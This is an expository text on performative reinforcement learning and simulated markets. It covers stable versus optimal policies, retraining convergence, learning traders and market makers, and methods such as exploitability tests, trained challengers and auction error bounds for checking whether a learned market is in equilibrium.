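If a share $x$ of the growers use the program, the harvest is $5+x$ and the price is $5-x$. Above about 42% adoption, the program's users earn less than the growers who keep their old habit. If everyone uses it, everyone earns 38% less than before. No single grower noticeably affects the price, so measuring one grower's impact would not reveal the problem.

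### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models the market's reaction by letting the environment depend on the deployed policy. When an agent deploys $\pi$, the transition probabilities become $P_\pi$ and the rewards become $r_\pi$. The value $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ is the expected discounted reward from following $\pi$ in the environment that $\pi'$ produces. Ordinary training compares policies $\pi$ while $\pi'$ stays fixed.

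A *performatively stable* policy $\pi_S$ is optimal in the environment that its own deployment creates, with that environment held fixed. A *performatively optimal* policy $\pi_P$ earns the most once the reaction is included:

$$V^{\pi_S}_{\pi_S} = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi_S}, \qquad V^{\pi_P}_{\pi_P} = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi} .$$

Both ideas come from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, who studied forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict.

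A pricing example shows how far the stable price can be from the optimal one. A shop with no costs sells $9-1.5\,\theta$ units a week at price $\theta$. It trains on last week's data and treats the number of units sold as fixed, so whenever it sells anything, it predicts that a higher price would bring in more money. The only stable price, which the shop has no reason to change, is 6, where it sells nothing. The optimal price is 3, at which it sells 4.5 units and takes in 13.5. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) gives the stable price as $\mu_0/\varepsilon$, where $\mu_0$ is base demand and $\varepsilon$ is price sensitivity, and the optimal price as half of that.

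Suppose the shop starts at the optimal price and each week raises it by 0.1 for every unit it sold the week before:

| Week | Price | Units sold | Revenue predicted from last week's sales | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 | | 13.50 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 15.53 | 13.20 |
| 2 | 3.83 | 3.25 | 14.66 | 12.46 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 2.76 | 13.52 | 11.49 |
| 10 | 5.41 | 0.89 | 5.64 | 4.79 |

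*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) reports the same drift toward the stable price in simulations with several goods. The stable policy can be the worst one available, as it is for this shop. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives another example, in which retraining converges to the model with the largest loss.

A real shop would know that customers buy less at higher prices and would include this in its model. The definitions then apply only to reactions the model leaves out, so the stable policy depends on what the modeller holds fixed.

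### Price-taking and market power again

If a single program plants all the fields in the cobweb market, the stable harvest is the competitive harvest of 5.45 crates, and the optimal harvest is the monopoly harvest of 3.53 crates. Stability corresponds to the equilibrium solution of a mean-field model, and optimality to the cooperative solution.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) makes the same connection through *performative power*, which measures how much a firm can change the behaviour of the people it deals with. A firm without this power can only optimise against current conditions, like a price-taker. The amount of power a firm has sets an upper limit on how much it can gain by also changing those conditions.

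Economists often measure market power by the Lerner index, the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price. In the cobweb market, the index is zero at the stable harvest and 55% at the optimal one. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that computing such measures requires a precise description of the market, while performative power is a causal effect that an experiment could estimate without that description.

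Papers on performative learning usually describe the stable policy as suboptimal. That is true for the firm that deploys it, but a modeller of many small competitors still needs the stable policy.

### Repeated retraining

Firms usually retrain a policy when they notice it is out of date. They estimate the new transition probabilities and rewards from recent data, find the best policy under those estimates and deploy it. This is the basic mean-field procedure, except that each new environment comes from the live market. If retraining no longer changes the policy, the policy is stable by definition. But retraining can also diverge, as it did for the growers who expected last season's price.

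Mandal and colleagues make the procedure converge by adding a penalty. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* $d(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In round $t$, the learner chooses the $d$ that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_t(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^2$$

among those that the current transition probabilities allow. The penalty keeps the policy from jumping when rewards change slightly. Let $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ be the most that rewards and transition probabilities can change when $d$ changes by a distance of 1. With $S$ states, retraining converges if

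$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4} .$$

Either a weak market reaction or a strong penalty can satisfy this condition, but a strong penalty also changes the outcome that retraining converges to. In the cobweb market, a penalty of $\lambda Q^2/2$ on a harvest of $Q$ crates makes retraining converge when $\lambda$ is above 0.17. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the program settles on 4.92 crates and a price of 5.08, which is 12% above the competitive price. By contrast, growers who moved their forecast only halfway to the latest price reached the competitive price.

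The general bound can require a very large penalty. For a problem the size of the coffee stall, with two states and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 6,800 even if the transitions never react and $\epsilon_r$ is only 0.01. With profits of around 1 a day, the learner would almost ignore profit and spread its visits as evenly as it could.

In practice, much smaller penalties can be enough. Mandal and colleagues ran simulations in which one agent steers a figure across a grid and a second can override the first agent's moves at a loss of reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, retraining converged when the second agent reacted smoothly to the first agent's policy, but not when it switched abruptly.

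The learner also has only the data that its deployed policy generates. A shop that has charged only 3 and 4 has no evidence about a price of 6. The limited-data version of the theorem therefore assumes that each deployed policy sufficiently covers the states and actions that the next policy would use.

### Markets that react slowly

A market may not finish reacting to a policy before the next round of retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models each round's environment as depending on both the previous environment and the deployed policy. If a market completes 15% of its remaining adjustment each round, it has completed 39% after three rounds and 80% after ten. A firm that retrains every round therefore keeps optimising for conditions that are about to change.

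One alternative is to keep each policy in place for several rounds and retrain only on data from the last one. Rank and colleagues propose a mixed method that uses data from all these rounds but gives recent rounds more weight. In their main experiments, it retrained every three rounds and drew about 30%, 33% and 37% of its data from the first, second and third. It settled faster than either of the other methods, although it retrained only a third as often as the one that retrained every round.

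Older data can also help when two firms react to each other. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), two firms repeatedly retrained their prices for 11 locations, and each firm's price affected the other's demand. Methods that used data from more past rounds oscillated less, though all methods ended with nearly the same losses.

### Searching for the optimal policy

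Retraining a stable policy further will not make it optimal, because each round ignores how the environment will react to the next policy. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) instead measure a policy's performance after the environment has reacted to it.

The shop could do this with two prices. At a price of 5 it sells 1.5 units, so retraining would raise the price. If it tries 5.1 and then 4.9, letting customers react each time, its revenue is about 6.89 and then 8.09. Revenue therefore falls by 6 for each unit increase in price, so the shop should charge less.

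Chen and Huang apply the same idea to whole policies. They shift all the action probabilities slightly in a random direction, measure the result, and do the same in the opposite direction. After averaging over many directions, they move the policy part of the way toward the actions with the largest estimated gains. They prove that this reaches a policy close to the optimum of the regularised problem if regularisation is strong enough relative to the reaction, a condition similar to the one for retraining.

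The number of evaluations grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. This may be practical in a simulator, but in a live market a single step that tests 100 directions needs 200 deployments, which takes almost four years if customers need a week to react to each one.

Izzo and colleagues need less experimentation because they assume a form for the distribution of demand and estimate how it shifts with the price. In their pricing simulation, the price first moved away from the optimum, then turned back once the estimate became accurate.

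### Deep-learning traders in a market that reacts

Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, modeled a stock market that includes both a trader's own impact and the effect of other learners. A representative investor holds most of the shares. This investor's demand, estimated from the reported holdings of American institutions between 1982 and 2021, depends on the price, on public facts such as profitability, and on an unobserved component that includes sentiment. The public facts and sentiment tend to revert to their averages, which makes stock returns partly predictable. If the learning traders buy 1% of a company's shares, the price rises by about 2.7%.

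The researchers simulated the stocks of ten real companies separately. One, two or five traders used DDPG to learn what share of their wealth to put into the stock, and kept the rest in a safe asset. The benchmark is a group of traders who know the equations behind the price and allow for their own impact on it.

The learners found the right general pattern. They bought more when public signals pointed to higher returns, and they invested a smaller share of their wealth when they were large enough to move the price. The next table gives average returns per period on new simulated data, inferred from the reported shortfalls. Wealth is the traders' combined wealth as a share of the stock's market value.

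| Traders | Wealth 1%: benchmark | Wealth 1%: learned | Wealth 10%: benchmark | Wealth 10%: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 3.3% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

A single small trader, the case closest to a back-test, does fairly well. Five traders with 10% between them lose money. Adding traders does not always worsen results, though, since two large traders do better than one.

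Gufler and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to a *learning externality*. During training, each trader tries random portfolios, which move the price and add noise to the data that the others learn from. To measure this, the researchers trained one trader alongside benchmark traders and then tested it against the usual learners. With five large traders, its return was 2.8% higher than that of a trader trained among other learners.

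Their second comparison suggests a smaller effect. When the other learners stopped experimenting before the trader began to train, its return improved by only 1.0 percentage point, out of a total shortfall of 3.0. The trader's failure to find the best response to fixed opponents added 2.9 points to the shortfall, and the opponents' mistakes reduced it by 0.9. The traders' experimentation was also extreme, since they chose portfolios entirely at random during training. Gufler and colleagues accept that this may overstate how much learning happens in live markets. They add that funds do retrain their models, and that even a policy trained only on past data learns from prices that earlier algorithms helped to set.

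The learners improved the market in some ways. Without them, 87% of the variance in price changes was unpredictable from public information. Five large learners raised this share to about 92%, compared with 95% for the benchmark traders. The learners also reduced volatility by 3.1%, compared with 4.6% for the benchmark traders.

The learners did much worse when the supply of shares rose temporarily. Benchmark traders absorbed 15% of the resulting price drop, while five large learners made it slightly worse. The learners took the lower price as a sign of weaker sentiment, which recovers only slowly. But the model keeps the number of shares constant, so the learners had no experience of such a shock, while the benchmark traders knew it would reverse. The result is therefore weak evidence about noisy training, though it shows a danger of relying on data without rare events.

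### Learning market making from anonymous records

Public records of orders usually do not show who placed them, so a program cannot learn from one trader's history of decisions. Ragel and Challet's *Data Time Travel and Consistent Market Making* proposes a way to use such records while accounting for the program's impact. If a market maker adds a buy order where the record has none, plain replay continues as if the order did not exist. The proposed method instead searches the same day for a similar moment after which someone did make that change, and continues from there. The two moments must have a similar gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the same side of the market must have more shares waiting at those prices. If no such moment exists, the replay moves on.

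They trained Q-learners on four days of trading in the French oil company Total, then tested them on the days not used for training. The figures are average gains per decision:

| Training data | Tested on plain replay | Tested with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| With jumps | 6.1 | 13.2 |

Ragel and Challet conclude that plain replay may make market making look harder to learn than it is. The table supports the narrower conclusion that most of the difference comes from the test and not from better training, since even programs trained on plain replay earned more when tested with jumps. Only live trading could show which test is more realistic. The traders who originally placed the matching orders may also have known something that the program does not, in which case the orders did not cause the price movements that followed.

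A market maker's pricing model can also change how prices move once many orders depend on it. *Performative Market Making* (2025) finds that the best strategy given this effect is generally not stable.

### When traders profit from raising the price

Back-tests often value a trader's shares at the current market price. In a live market, this gives every trader that owns shares a reason to push the price up. Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, study this incentive with two agents. One represents all market makers and decides how strongly trades move the price. The other represents the traders they serve and decides how much to trade.

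Trades happen at the expected next price, so trading brings no expected profit. Each agent's expected gain is the expected price rise times the number of shares it holds. Both agents hold shares, so both gain when the price rises. In simulations, they learned to let purchases raise the price while sales left it almost unchanged.

Even a partial asymmetry has large effects. If purchases and sales are equally likely, but a purchase raises the price by 4% and a sale lowers it by 1%, the price doubles relative to its fundamental value in about 50 rounds. Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of learning rules reaches such overpricing in finite time, provided each update moves toward it on average. The incentive disappears if total holdings are zero, as in a prediction market where every bet is matched by an opposite bet.

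Foscari and colleagues do not predict that real prices will rise without limit. Their model has no outside investors who could sell an overpriced asset, and its two agents own all the shares, so they could never both sell to realise their gains. The result is still a warning that agents rewarded for the market value of their holdings may learn to push up prices through their own trades. A modeller could remove this incentive by valuing holdings at a price that excludes the effect of those trades.

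### From the record to the live market

Before deployment, a firm can estimate its impact by randomly varying the size and timing of small orders and following the price long enough to see the reaction. Foscari and colleagues use the common empirical finding that impact grows with the square root of order size. By that rule, orders at 1% of the planned size have 10% of the full impact, so a firm that scaled up its estimate in proportion to order size would overestimate the full impact tenfold.

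The next step is to simulate other traders adopting the policy. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has called for testing in multi-agent sandboxes. Gufler and colleagues recommend testing a program first in a market where prices react but rivals' behaviour stays constant, and then among other learners. The order matters less if the policy is already frozen, because it no longer learns from noisy data. The firm can then increase the share of simulated traders who use the new policy until it stops outperforming the old one. In the growers' market, this happens at 42%.

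Live deployment should also proceed in stages, with the firm recording the prices and volumes it expects at each stage and comparing them with the results. This would have warned the shop after one week, when it took in 13.20 instead of the predicted 15.53. In noisier markets, a stage small enough to be safe may be too small to have a detectable effect. If 10% of growers adopt the program, the price falls by 0.1. If weather typically moves the price by 0.5, it takes about 100 seasons to distinguish this fall from chance. At 40% adoption it takes about seven seasons, but by then most of the program's advantage has gone.

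A firm with many separate markets can learn faster by deploying the policy in some of them and comparing their prices and profits with those in the rest. Comparing users and non-users within one market can be misleading. When 30% of growers use the program, they earn 13.2 and the others earn 13.1, with both figures scaled to the whole market's fields. The program appears to work, but all the growers earned 14.6 before anyone used it.

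## Checking whether a simulated market is in equilibrium

A firm can compare its predictions with a live market, but a modeller who has only a simulation needs another way to tell whether the simulated prices are meaningful. A flat reward curve shows that learning has stopped, which can happen for reasons unrelated to equilibrium. Many modellers nonetheless treat the market as settled once the curves are flat.

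### Why rewards level off

Prices sometimes level off only because the agents have stopped exploring. In the by-product market of Mastio and colleagues, sellers choose among 30 price levels, and a temperature that controls how much they explore falls by 0.4% a step. After 1,000 steps it has fallen to about 2% of its starting value, unless it reaches a preset minimum first. Prices level off, as the researchers expected from the falling temperature, but they would also level off at bad prices if sellers hardly tried anything new.

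Other algorithms slow down by design. Laurière and colleagues point out that the updates in fictitious play keep shrinking, so small changes between rounds don't prove that the market is in equilibrium. After 1,000 rounds, a new best response can shift the average by at most about 0.001, however far the market is from equilibrium.

A process can also settle on the wrong outcome. In the crowding game with the doubled cost, the regularised procedure at a temperature of 0.75 settles where an agent could still gain about 0.10 by always going left. In the labour-market test, the lone employer levelled off because it had learned to profit from its monopsony.

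Rewards may even flatten before the agents have finished adapting to one another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*, Shao, Shen and Laurière (2024) trained large coalitions whose members cooperate with each other and compete with other coalitions. In one game, one coalition's rewards stopped rising after about 2,000 episodes and the other's after about 3,000, but the policies came close to an equilibrium only after about 4,000. The researchers detected this by also measuring how much each coalition could gain by changing its policy.

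### Exploitability in a crowd

That gain is the exploitability of a policy. In the earlier mean-field notation, where $\mu^\pi$ is the field that policy $\pi$ produces, it is

$$\mathcal E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\mu^\pi) - J(\pi;\mu^\pi).$$

It is never negative and is zero exactly when $\pi$ is an equilibrium policy. A modeller can compute it by solving one decision problem against a fixed field, without knowing the equilibrium.

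Take a crowd in which each person goes left or right and loses the share of people on the chosen side. Suppose everyone goes left with probability 0.6. The 60% on the left lose 0.6 each and the 40% on the right lose 0.4, so the average payoff is

$$-(0.6\times0.6 + 0.4\times0.4) = -0.52 .$$

One person's choice does not change the shares, so the best response is always to go right, for a payoff of −0.40. The exploitability is 0.12. At an even split, either side gives a payoff of −0.5, so the exploitability is zero.

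The figure of 0.12 is an average over the policy's random choice. A person who is on the left could gain 0.20 by switching, while a person on the right could gain nothing. The average can therefore be small even when a few agents make large mistakes. If one household in a thousand could gain 10 and the rest could gain nothing, the average gain is 0.01.

Prices can also be inaccurate when exploitability is low. The growers who plant 5 crates out of habit could each gain only 2.9% by switching to a best response, yet their price is 10% above its equilibrium value. Even a tolerance of 1% of profit would allow a price nearly 6% too high. In the labour-market test, errors that barely reduced the firm's profit could change tightness substantially. Before accepting a level of exploitability as small enough, a modeller should work out how large a price error it allows.

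### Training a challenger

In a complex model, nobody can list all the alternative policies. The practical substitute is to train a new agent, the challenger, against the finished market:

1. Freeze every policy in the form in which the results will use it.
2. Replace one agent with a fresh learner. If the others' policies depend on prices or on past actions, let them react as those policies prescribe, but do not let them learn.
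3. Train the challenger. With everyone else frozen, it faces a stationary environment.
4. Run the challenger and the original policy on the same new random draws, and compare their average payoffs.
5. Repeat for each type of agent, with several seeds and at least two algorithms. Measure the largest gain again on draws that played no part in choosing it.

The last step matters because the best of twenty noisy results is usually partly luck.

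Apart from sampling noise, a trained challenger gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If it gains 3%, the market is at least 3% away from equilibrium by this measure. If it gains nothing, there may be no better policy, or the challenger may have failed to find one. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that no perfect method exists for finding best responses with neural networks, and they derive no upper bound for their simulated economy. In the stock-market simulation, a challenger like the DDPG traders would have missed a gain of 2.9 percentage points, even against opponents that had stopped experimenting.

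A modeller can measure this weakness by testing the challenger against a policy with a known flaw. In the crowd, a challenger that faces the 60:40 policy should find a gain of 0.12. If it finds only 0.05, its result against the real policy deserves little trust. Starting one challenger from the frozen policy also helps, because it then only has to improve on that policy instead of relearning the whole task.

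When even one such training run takes too much computation, Laurière and colleagues suggest comparing the current policy with a finite set of alternatives, such as the policies from earlier rounds. This is quick, but it can miss better policies that did not appear during training.

### What the challenger may move and see

The result also depends on how much the challenger can influence prices. The next table compares two challengers in the cobweb market, one that takes the price as given and one that controls the whole harvest.

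| Outcome under test | Gain of a price-taking challenger | Gain of a challenger that controls the harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive harvest, 5.45 crates | 0 | 42% |
| Monopoly harvest, 3.53 crates | 42% | 0 |

A modeller who uses the wrong challenger would reject the competitive equilibrium and accept the monopoly as a model of small growers. The challenger should be able to move the price exactly as much as the participant it represents.

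A similar confusion arises when a whole group deviates together, as in Curry and colleagues' test of their simulated economy. Such a test can reject an equilibrium or accept a state that isn't one. Laurière and colleagues' survey includes a population version of the prisoner's dilemma that shows both errors. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns $3x-(1-x)$ and a defector earns $4x$, so the average payoff is $3x$.

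When everyone cooperates, each player earns 3. The group cannot do better, but a single defector would earn 4. When everyone defects, each earns 0 and nobody can gain by switching alone, but the group could gain by cooperating. A test of whether the group can gain by deviating together would accept the first outcome and reject the second, even though the second is the only equilibrium among individuals. Shao and colleagues also let whole groups deviate, which is correct in their games because each coalition acts as one player.

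The result depends just as much on what the challenger may observe. In the market whose growers all ignore the weather, a challenger with the same information cannot improve on their planting. A challenger that knows the weather added 2 crates last season expects a lower price, plants 4.25 crates instead of the others' 5.45, and earns 0.6 more (with all figures scaled to the whole market). The test with an equally informed challenger checks for a restricted perceptions equilibrium, while the test with a better-informed one checks for rational expectations. A modeller should report which test a figure refers to.

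Comparing the exploitability of different algorithms can mislead when challengers have information that the players lack. In their larger games, Shao and colleagues compared their method with a baseline whose players saw only their own coalition's distribution, while the challengers could see every coalition's. Part of the baseline's exploitability may therefore come from missing information rather than poor learning. The comparison still shows the value of the full method, which improved on its baselines by at least 30% on average in every game.

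### One-period and longer deviations

Many studies test only whether an agent could gain by changing a single action, which takes far less computation than training a challenger. Mastio and colleagues calculated what each seller would have earned at every other price level in the same step, with the other sellers' actions unchanged. The gap between what sellers earned and what they would have earned at the best price fell toward zero, which is their evidence that the sellers were close to a Nash equilibrium.

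Testing one period is enough in that market because firms store nothing and frozen sellers do not react to past prices. The test is strict in one respect, since it picks the best price after seeing what the rivals did, which no seller could do. However, the published curves show a rolling median over 50 steps, which can be near zero even if sellers make expensive mistakes in a large minority of steps.

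When today's action affects tomorrow's state, a one-period test can still be enough, provided it covers every state. Let $\delta$ be the most an agent could gain, in any state, by changing one action and then returning to its frozen policy. A new policy can collect at most this gain in each period, so its total discounted gain is at most

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

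If $\delta$ is zero, deviating for more than one period cannot be profitable either. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a one-period gain of 0.01 allows a total gain of up to 0.20.

It is easy to overlook that the condition must hold in every state. The audited pricing algorithms passed one-round tests at their usual prices, but a full best response beat them by leading them into states where their policies were poor. If the model is too large to check every state, the modeller needs a challenger that can change its whole policy.

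### Auctions: learned equilibria with error bounds

Auction research has gone further than most market simulations in verifying equilibrium, partly because some auctions have known equilibria. Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical items one after the other to three bidders, each of whom wants one item and privately knows its value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. In equilibrium, each bidder bids a third of its value in the first round, and the two who remain bid half of theirs in the second. A learner must find a function from values to bids for each round.

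*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) trains neural networks to bid in multi-stage auctions, using PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method. It tests the learned strategies with a program that uses about two million simulated games to search for a better response. The search covers bidding rules that distinguish 64 levels of each signal and bid. A test takes about two minutes for two rounds and five hours for four, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

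These are the average results for PPO over ten runs:

| Auction | Distance from equilibrium bids | Loss against equilibrium opponents | Estimated exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid, 2 rounds | 0.0054 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Winner pays own bid, 4 rounds | 0.0056 | 0.0000 | −0.0016 |
| Winner pays second-highest bid, 2 rounds | 0.0068 | −0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Winner pays second-highest bid, 4 rounds | 0.0072 | 0.0000 | 0.0039 |

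A bidder in the two-round auctions earns 0.25 on average in equilibrium, so all these losses are small. The −0.0016 in the last column must be an error, because true exploitability cannot be negative. The program overstates the gain if it simulates too few games, because it then picks bids that did well by chance, and it understates the gain if its grid is too coarse to include good bids. A reading of a few thousandths in the four-round auctions is therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

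Pieroth and colleagues prove that, with a fine enough grid and enough simulations, the estimated gain is at least as large as the true gain from any smooth bidding rule. The proof assumes that payoffs vary continuously with bids. Auctions violate this assumption because a tiny increase in a bid can turn a loser into a winner, so the evidence that the test works for auctions comes from cases with known answers.

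Giving each bidder its own network uncovered an asymmetric equilibrium in the two-round auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Training consistently led two bidders to bid more in the first round than in the known symmetric equilibrium, and the third to bid less. The bidders' estimated exploitability was between 0.0005 and 0.0009, and they earned almost the same amounts, 0.2466 and 0.2476. Pieroth and colleagues found no earlier report of this equilibrium. A single shared network could not have produced it, because all bidders would have followed the same rule.

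*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) goes further and derives an upper bound on what a bidder could gain by changing strategy. Its bidders use step functions, with one bid for each small interval of values. For a fixed bid, a bidder's expected payoff is a straight line in its value. The best achievable payoff is the highest of many such lines, so within an interval it never rises above the line that joins its endpoints. The largest possible gain therefore occurs at an endpoint, and checking finitely many values covers all of them.

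Thoma and colleagues bound the gain over several rounds by adding up the largest gains from changing the bid in one round at a time, along the worst possible sequence of events. For example, if no bidder can gain more than 0.001 in any of four rounds, no plan for the whole auction can gain more than 0.004. The bound holds for every value a bidder may have and after every history, whereas Pieroth and colleagues average over values.

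Thoma and colleagues applied this method to an auction with no known solution. Two local bidders each want a different item, a global bidder wants both, and the auctioneer sells the items one after the other. The computed bound was 0.000147, compared with a value of up to 2 that the global bidder places on the pair. The theorem is exact, but the program finds the best bids at the endpoints by numerical search and random sampling, so the computed bound could still be slightly too low. The method also takes a lot of computation, between 3 and 176 processor-core hours in the auctions with known equilibria.

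Both approaches suit games with few rounds and simple choices. Correlated values also make the check harder, because a bidder's own value carries information about its rivals' values. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) did not report estimated exploitability for such cases, because computing it requires drawing the rivals' values conditional on the bidder's own. Pieroth and colleagues estimated it for bidders with noisy information about a common value, as in auctions of oil-drilling rights, and found losses below 0.002.

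### Checks on the rest of the market

Exploitability tests one agent's decisions at the prices the simulation produces. It does not show whether those prices balance the market, or whether the market has other equilibria.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between supply and demand | Prices that do not clear the market, accounting errors | Bad decisions at market-clearing prices |
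| Forecast errors | Beliefs that the agents could correct from their own information | Bad decisions based on correct forecasts |
| Other seeds and starting points | Several equilibria, unfinished training | Equilibria that the algorithm never reaches |
| Exact solution of a small version | Coding errors, unintended market power | Problems that appear only at full size |
| More agents | Influence that should vanish in a large market | Errors that all agents share |
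| Slower and faster updates | Cycles, an accidental switch to the planner's problem | Biases that do not depend on speed |

The habitual growers would pass the first two checks, although they plant the wrong amount. An average forecast error of zero is not enough, since even the growers who ignore the weather achieve that. Regressing forecast errors on everything the agents could have known would show what they overlook. A market-clearing test applies only if the model's market is supposed to clear. Curry and colleagues' economy rations scarce goods, so a shortage there is a result of the model rather than an error.

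If training runs with different random seeds end at different prices, measuring exploitability at each end point helps distinguish multiple equilibria from incomplete training. Trying another algorithm also helps, because a method that usually works well can fail on a particular game. Online mirror descent did well in most of Laurière and colleagues' tests, but it seemed not to converge in a game where two crowds had to avoid each other, which the basic procedure solved almost immediately.

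The modeller can add agents while shrinking each one's share of the market in proportion. If the price keeps moving toward the competitive level, this suggests that the agents had market power in the smaller version. The finite-agent bounds indicate how much of the remaining gap could be due to chance. Changing how fast the agents update should not move a true equilibrium, but the market may stop converging to it, as can happen in the cobweb market when growers expect the last price to repeat.

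### A checklist

1. Write down what one real participant can influence and observe, and build the challenger to match.
2. Solve a small version exactly, and compare its prices and policies with the learned ones.
3. Freeze the policies of the full model, then measure market-clearing and forecast errors.
4. Plant a known flaw to find out how much a challenger can miss.
5. Train challengers for every type of agent, and report the largest gain with its sampling error. Compute an upper bound if the model is small enough.
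6. Translate that gain into a possible error in the price or quantity under study.
7. Repeat with other seeds, starting points and algorithms, and with separate networks where agents shared one.
8. Change the number of agents and the speed of updates, and repeat the exploitability test wherever the outcome moves.
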